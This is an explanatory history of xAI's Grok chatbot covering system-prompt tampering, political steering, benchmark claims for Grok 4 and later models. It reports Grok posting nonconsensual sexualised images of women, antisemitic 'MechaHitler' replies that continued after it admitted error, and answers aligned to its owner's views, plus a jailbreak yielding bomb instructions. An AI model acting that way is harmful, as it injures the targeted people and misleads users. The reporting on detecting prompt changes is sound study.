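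A much larger scandal came in the winter of 2025–26, when users tagged @grok under photographs of women and had it post sexualised versions without the women's consent. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) later analysed the practice.

### Early attempts to steer Grok's politics

Musk had promised an alternative to "woke" AI, and some of those who wanted one were quickly disappointed. Two weeks after the launch to subscribers, the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that Grok was "near as woke" as ChatGPT. A Washington Post story in the Press Herald confirmed that Grok said trans women were women and vaccines did not cause autism. Musk replied that the internet, which Grok was trained on, was "overrun with woke nonsense".

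David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, had given Grok several political orientation tests, which measure agreement with a series of statements. He found its answers left of centre and broadly similar to ChatGPT's, probably because both models had learned from similar text. Musk said that a chart of one result "exaggerates the situation", but promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did, but still concluded overall that its answers "tend to often be left of center", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023).

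In February 2025, days after the launch of Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and found in its reasoning an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump did. xAI co-founder Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. He described the person as a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said Musk had not been involved. He also pointed out that xAI deliberately let users see its system prompts. That openness helped to expose the instruction, but one employee had still been able to change what Grok told the public about Musk.

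The answer changed again within two months. The Decoder (2025) found in April that both Grok-2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump and called the question inconclusive. Rephrasing the question made no difference, so the reporter suspected a deliberate change. The evidence is circumstantial, since a change in search results could also have affected both models.

### "White genocide" in May 2025

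On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer about attacks on white farmers that didn't mention baseball. Musk and Trump had been promoting the genocide claim, for which there is no good evidence. Grok's replies did not simply endorse it, and the reply to the pitcher question noted that South African courts had rejected it.

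xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not name the person responsible. The altered prompt never became public either, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out, so outsiders could not check the explanation. That same week Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and later attributed this to a programming error.

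### July 2025

The worst episode began in June, when Musk complained about one of Grok's answers to a user. The answer was that right-wing political violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk called it a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" (Serrano, *'Major Fail'*). He then asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke was not real and that Michelle Obama was a man.

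On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Its published system prompt now contained two new instructions, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and to make politically incorrect claims freely "as long as they are well substantiated". Fortune (2025) noted that the previous prompt had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to the media and mainstream authority.

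On 8 July a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in floods at a Christian camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames often turned up in left-wing activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. Asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It then described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in a 1992 video game. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted it had misidentified the person behind the account, then continued making antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation. xAI disabled Grok's replies that afternoon.

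Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised on the night of 11 July and gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the surrounding software had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, and they stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI ran tests on the wording to find the lines that mattered, and identified three:

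- Grok should tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines together led Grok to prioritize matching the thread over answering responsibly, so it repeated and reinforced hateful posts. The company removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt. It also said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

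This mechanism is plausible, and it would explain why Grok kept returning to the same abuse after admitting its mistake. But Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the "politically correct" line did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history. Before xAI's statement, he had suspected the two published instructions from early July. xAI blamed something else, though it had removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims after the incident.

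The three lines may not fully explain the replies, even if they triggered them. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the system prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. Musk also blamed more than the prompt. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model before it is given any instructions.

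### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic replies, and users soon noticed something odd. Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead. That time it answered "Palestine".

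The news agency AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok 4 also consulted Musk's posts when asked whether humans should colonise Mars. Nothing in the system prompt told it to do this. Willison guessed that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more broadly and set out both sides in a table.

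xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". A similar problem arose when people asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, and sometimes found the MechaHitler jokes.

xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another instruction told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The searches were probably unintended, then, and they show that Musk's views could affect the answers even when nobody at xAI had written an instruction to that effect.

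### What the New York Times measured

In September 2025 the New York Times published a more systematic test. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with system prompts from different dates. This let them measure the effect of the prompts, which would have been hard to separate from other influences in old posts on X. But the test left out the surrounding threads, which had mattered so much on 8 July.

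By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Some individual answers changed sharply. The table includes one example from WBUR (2025), in which Musk disliked Grok's reply to a user and promised to "fix" it by morning.

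| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | It could not say without neutral statistics (May) | The left was associated with more violent incidents (July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |

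The reporters also tried a business version of Grok that ran without these instructions. Its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift. On 15 July xAI restored the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

### Correcting a bias or adding one

xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". If the web gives language models a left-wing slant, as Rozado's results suggest, then some push to the right could be a correction. In a later round of four tests, Rozado found Grok 3 closer to the centre than its rivals. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from a company that sells AI testing tools, placed Grok to the right of most other models but still left of centre. It also found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested.

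Nor did Grok simply repeat its owner's opinions. A month after the launch of Grok 3, it was contradicting Musk on immigration, trans rights and diversity programmes, according to The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking.’*

These results make it hard to call Grok a mouthpiece, but they do not show whether xAI was correcting errors. "The centre" depends on how it is measured. Rozado's tests put ChatGPT on the left, while the Times treated similar answers as neutral. The question about political violence is a better test because it concerns facts. Musk objected to an answer supported by research, and the new prompt produced one closer to his view. Telling Grok to assume media bias also meant telling it to discount the kind of source that had made its answers about the German election mostly accurate.

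The critics' best evidence is that several changes came soon after Musk said publicly that he disliked an answer. This timing does not show that he ordered the February or May instructions, and xAI denied that he was involved in the February ones. But a company trying to remove bias would want to test for errors in both directions, and xAI published no such test to justify these changes. Musk has also continued to promote the slant as a feature. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he advertised a later model with the words "Grok 4.20 is BASED", using approving internet slang for being unafraid to offend.

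xAI deserves some credit for publishing its prompts, which made the Times's comparison much easier. But the prompts behind the May and July failures were missing from what it had published, so outsiders need ways to detect changes for themselves. Kröger and Barkett tested one. They asked a model the same questions under two prompts and used a statistical test to check whether the answers differed by more than chance. With Grok 4's real prompt and a version rewritten to favour conservative Christianity, the method caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases. It can reveal that something has changed, but even a typing error in a prompt can set it off, and someone still has to read the answers to see which way they moved.

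## Grok 4: the claim to be the smartest AI, tested (July 2025 to December 2026)

Musk presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream on the night of 9 July 2025. He called it "the smartest AI in the world", as he had called Grok 3 five months earlier. Neither he nor his staff mentioned the antisemitic replies that Grok had posted the day before. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* reports that his claims grew during the event, from "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" to "Ph.D. level in everything" a few minutes later and "better than Ph.D. level" a minute after that.

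Knowing more than a graduate student across all disciplines at once is a fairly modest achievement, since no student has studied them all. Being better than PhD level in every subject would mean outperforming specialists in their own fields, and xAI's evidence was mostly scores on exam questions.

*xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) also records several predictions that Musk made with dates. He said Grok might discover new technologies "as soon as later this year", and that he would be "shocked" if it had not done so by the end of 2026. He said it might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years. He also expected the first really good AI video game in 2026, and probably the first watchable AI film.

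Musk had said he would be shocked if Grok had not discovered new technology by the end of 2026. By early December, no well-known technology or piece of physics had been credited to Grok 4. His two-year deadline for new physics runs until July 2027, but a later model would probably have to make the discovery. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4* already lists the model as deprecated. No game or film made by Grok had won wide recognition either. Grok 4 produces only text, so it could write a game's code or a film's script but not produce the footage. Musk's team had also made a more modest promise, a coding model in August 2025, and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 at the end of that month.

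### What xAI changed

After pretraining Grok 3, xAI used reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a computer could check. For Grok 4, xAI ran this stage on its Colossus cluster "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much computing as before, according to its launch post, *Grok 4* (2025).

Musk told viewers that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", which is hard to reconcile with that description. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 took about 15 times as much computing to train as Grok-2. A reinforcement learning stage as large as Grok 3's pretraining would roughly double the total, to about 30 times. Musk probably got 100 by multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining, from Grok-2 to Grok 3, by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from Grok 3 to Grok 4, although these are separate stages of training.

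The practice problems also covered more subjects. xAI had previously used mainly mathematics and programming, and said it had now collected checkable problems in "many more domains", without naming them. A physics problem with one numerical answer is checkable in this sense, unlike an essay.

xAI also trained Grok 4 to use tools. The model can interrupt its reasoning to write a search query or a short program. Software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Since training rewards good final answers, the model can learn when a search is worth making and what to look for.

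In xAI's example, a user vaguely remembered a popular post about a "crazy word puzzle" involving legs. Grok searched X and found that the puzzle was a recent edition of Connections, a New York Times game, with a category of words ending in the sound of a leg part ("decaf" for calf, "Disney" for knee). It then searched for popular posts complaining about the puzzle. The same tendency to search led Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions.

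Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month compared with $30 for the standard Grok 4, runs several copies of the model on a problem in parallel and has them compare their answers. Unlike the voting behind Grok 3's disputed AIME score, this method can in principle expose a mistake that most copies share if one copy reasons correctly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

xAI's scores on Humanity's Last Exam give a rough idea of what the tools and parallel agents added. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which range from classics to quantum chemistry and sometimes include images. The figures below are those in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The Grok scores come from xAI's internal testing.

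| Model | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | no | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 | yes | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | yes | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 26.9% |
| o3 | yes | 24.9% |

Tools raised Grok 4's score by 13.2 percentage points, or about 330 questions, and parallel agents raised it by another 5.8 points, or about 145 questions. Without tools, Grok 4 scored about as well as its rivals did with tools.

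Web access also lets a model look up an answer instead of working it out. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that Grok 4 Heavy often came across published solutions to competition problems this way. xAI did not explain in its post whether or how it had prevented this on the exam.

xAI also advertised Heavy as the first model to score 50% on the exam. The exact figure was 50.7%, and it covers only the questions without images. Heavy's 44.4% on the full exam implies that it did considerably worse on the questions with images, unless xAI used different settings for the two runs. The lower number is the one to compare with other models' scores on the full exam.

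### Tests by outsiders

Artificial Analysis, which combines a range of benchmarks into one index, gave Grok 4 a score of 73, the highest at the time. Willison's *Grok 4* lists the rival scores as 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for DeepSeek's R1 and 64 for Claude Opus 4. The three-point lead is small, but Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself.

Grok 4 had a clearer lead on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. It scored 15.9%, against about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4. That was the best result of any public model, though it still meant failing about five puzzles in six. The score is one of the best-supported numbers from the launch, because the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the test, confirmed xAI's results on puzzles the company had not seen and approved the slide Musk's team showed.

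xAI reported a large lead on Vending-Bench too, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694 over five runs, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human players. Musk joked that a million vending machines would pay for xAI's chips.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, mostly in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR put Grok 4's horizon at about 1 hour 50 minutes, the longest it had measured, followed by o3's at about 1 hour 32 minutes. At an 80% success rate, o3 and Claude Opus 4 led instead, with horizons of about 20 minutes.

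METR added Grok 4 to its results on 20 July 2025. On 6 August, four weeks after Grok 4's launch, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5, which took the lead on its time horizon measure with about 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Epoch AI's study of Grok 4's mathematics

xAI paid Epoch AI to examine Grok 4's mathematics more closely, and Epoch AI kept full editorial control. The payment is a reason for some caution, but the study was a good deal more critical than xAI's own account.

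Epoch AI combined independent results on 105 high school competition problems from AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and a mock AIME. Grok 4 scored 88%, about three problems better than the previous record of 85%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high shared.

Epoch AI called Grok 4's usual method "grinding". One AIME problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise around the origin and asks where it meets the original curve in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 and its rivals work out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute the original equation into it, and solve

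3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

There is a shorter way. Because the parabola is symmetrical, rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Reflection leaves points on that line where they are, so the two curves must meet wherever the parabola crosses it. This leaves only

x² + √3x − 4 = 0,

which gives x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31. Both methods are correct, but Grok 4's gains came from doing longer calculations more reliably. It was the first model MathArena tested to solve a problem about random points in a hexagon, which it did with a quadruple integral. The official solution builds up from a simple result about triangles.

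This approach fails when there is little to calculate. In one problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail must cross a grid with hidden monsters, and the solution depends on an unexpected strategy. Grok 4 did not solve it in any of its ten attempts, although it sometimes reached the right number by an invalid argument.

Epoch AI also found some of xAI's charts misleading. The charts included higher AIME and HMMT scores that Grok 4 had achieved by running Python programs, though contestants must solve these problems by hand. One problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, so a program can count the ones that work. Without a program, Grok 4 found the answer in only 2 of 100 attempts. Epoch AI found xAI's AIME and HMMT results statistically indistinguishable from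 MathArena's.

Grok 4 Heavy's result on the 2025 US math olympiad was harder to judge because xAI marked the proofs itself. xAI reported a score of 61.9%, or 26 of 42 points. Grok 3 had averaged 2 points on the same problems. xAI told Epoch AI that Heavy reliably solved three of the six problems, which would be worth 21 points, and sometimes earned 5 or 6 points on each of the two hardest.

Epoch AI's tester found errors in xAI's best solutions to both of those. One relied on a step that works only for a finite number of points, when the problem involved infinitely many. The other shared out fractions of cupcakes, but the problem required whole ones. If xAI marked the other three fairly, Heavy would still score 50% with no credit for these two, which is a big improvement on Grok 3 but less impressive than the advertised score.

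MathArena tested Grok 4 more strictly on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each solution, it generated 32 answers, had the model choose the best through a knockout tournament, and gave the winner to graders who did not know which model wrote it. Grok 4 scored 12%. Most of its answers gave a final result with no proof.

xAI then supplied a short prompt that it had used in training. This produced longer answers and raised the score to 21%, but none of them earned more than 3 of the 7 points available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in Epoch AI's comparison to solve any problem completely. Google and OpenAI announced scores equivalent to 83% for experimental systems that they had not released. MathArena could not test Heavy because it had no API, though choosing the best of 32 answers should have given Grok 4 some of the same benefit.

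Grok 4's training may explain much of the difference between its short answers and its proofs, because a program cannot easily check an argument in ordinary language.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark, is less vulnerable to leaked answers because its problems are private. They range from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research. Grok 4 scored 14% and 12% in two runs, behind only o4-mini among the models Epoch AI had tested. It solved six problems that none of the others had, although some of those solutions may have been luck. It also solved one of 48 problems in a separate, harder set.

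Epoch AI also hired two mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to try the standard version of Grok 4. Both were impressed by how well it searched the literature, and Naskręcki thought it might become his first choice for that. Panova, however, described its style as "mastering handwaving and proofs by intimidation". Both found its proofs about as good as those of other leading models but inadequate for research, so they did not find Grok 4 "better than Ph.D. level" in mathematics.

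Epoch AI concluded that the huge increase in reinforcement learning had produced clear but incremental progress. It still considered Grok 4 impressive for such a young company.

### Complaints and the missing model card

Some early users reported that Grok 4 made more simple coding mistakes than Claude or Gemini, while others thought it just had different strengths. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the education company DataCamp, told Scientific American that it had done well on mathematics and programming in his tests, but warned that it might struggle with large code bases. It also fell short when he asked it to analyse a 170-page PDF. Hackers got it to give instructions for making bombs. These reports show that the problems existed, but not how common they were.

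xAI released Grok 4, like Grok 3, without a model card. Willison pointed this out the day after the launch, and said that xAI would have to do "a lot better" if it wanted developers to build on Grok after the antisemitic replies. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch without documenting any safety tests. Both worked for competitors, but they had a point. Without a card, outsiders could not tell what dangers xAI had tested for, or whether it had tested for any.

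xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It covered subjects such as harmful requests and knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons.

### Grok after Grok 4

On 30 April 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning used their output to train its own. Musk first said that AI companies generally do this. When pressed, he answered "partly", in the New York Times wording that TechRound repeats, or "partially", according to Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the trial's biggest revelation so far. None of these accounts has him naming a version of Grok, so it is unclear whether the admission covers Grok 4. The admission is in tension with his explanation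 in 2024 that Grok-2 was late because xAI was removing other models' text from its training data.

Grok's newer versions have come close to the leading models. In June 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.5 was close to Anthropic's Claude Opus and might exceed it, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). In July it placed fourth with a score of 54, two points behind Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed it within eight days, as Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) recorded. Grok 4's earlier score of 73 is not comparable with Grok 4.5's, because Artificial Analysis had since moved its index to harder tests. Even a minor update to the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August, apparently raised Grok 4.5's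 score from 54 to 56. On the updated index, Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind two Anthropic models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

Musk was less positive that month. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and he reportedly told its staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026) attributes this to a report by The Information based on five anonymous insiders. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. SpaceXAI, as xAI was now called, reported in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and electrical engineering at a much lower price, but lost by 20 points on long command-line tasks. Musk had promised in June to release a new model every month for the rest of the year, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement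 Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November. In October he had also said that xAI's assistant, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", according to Constantin's *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (2026).
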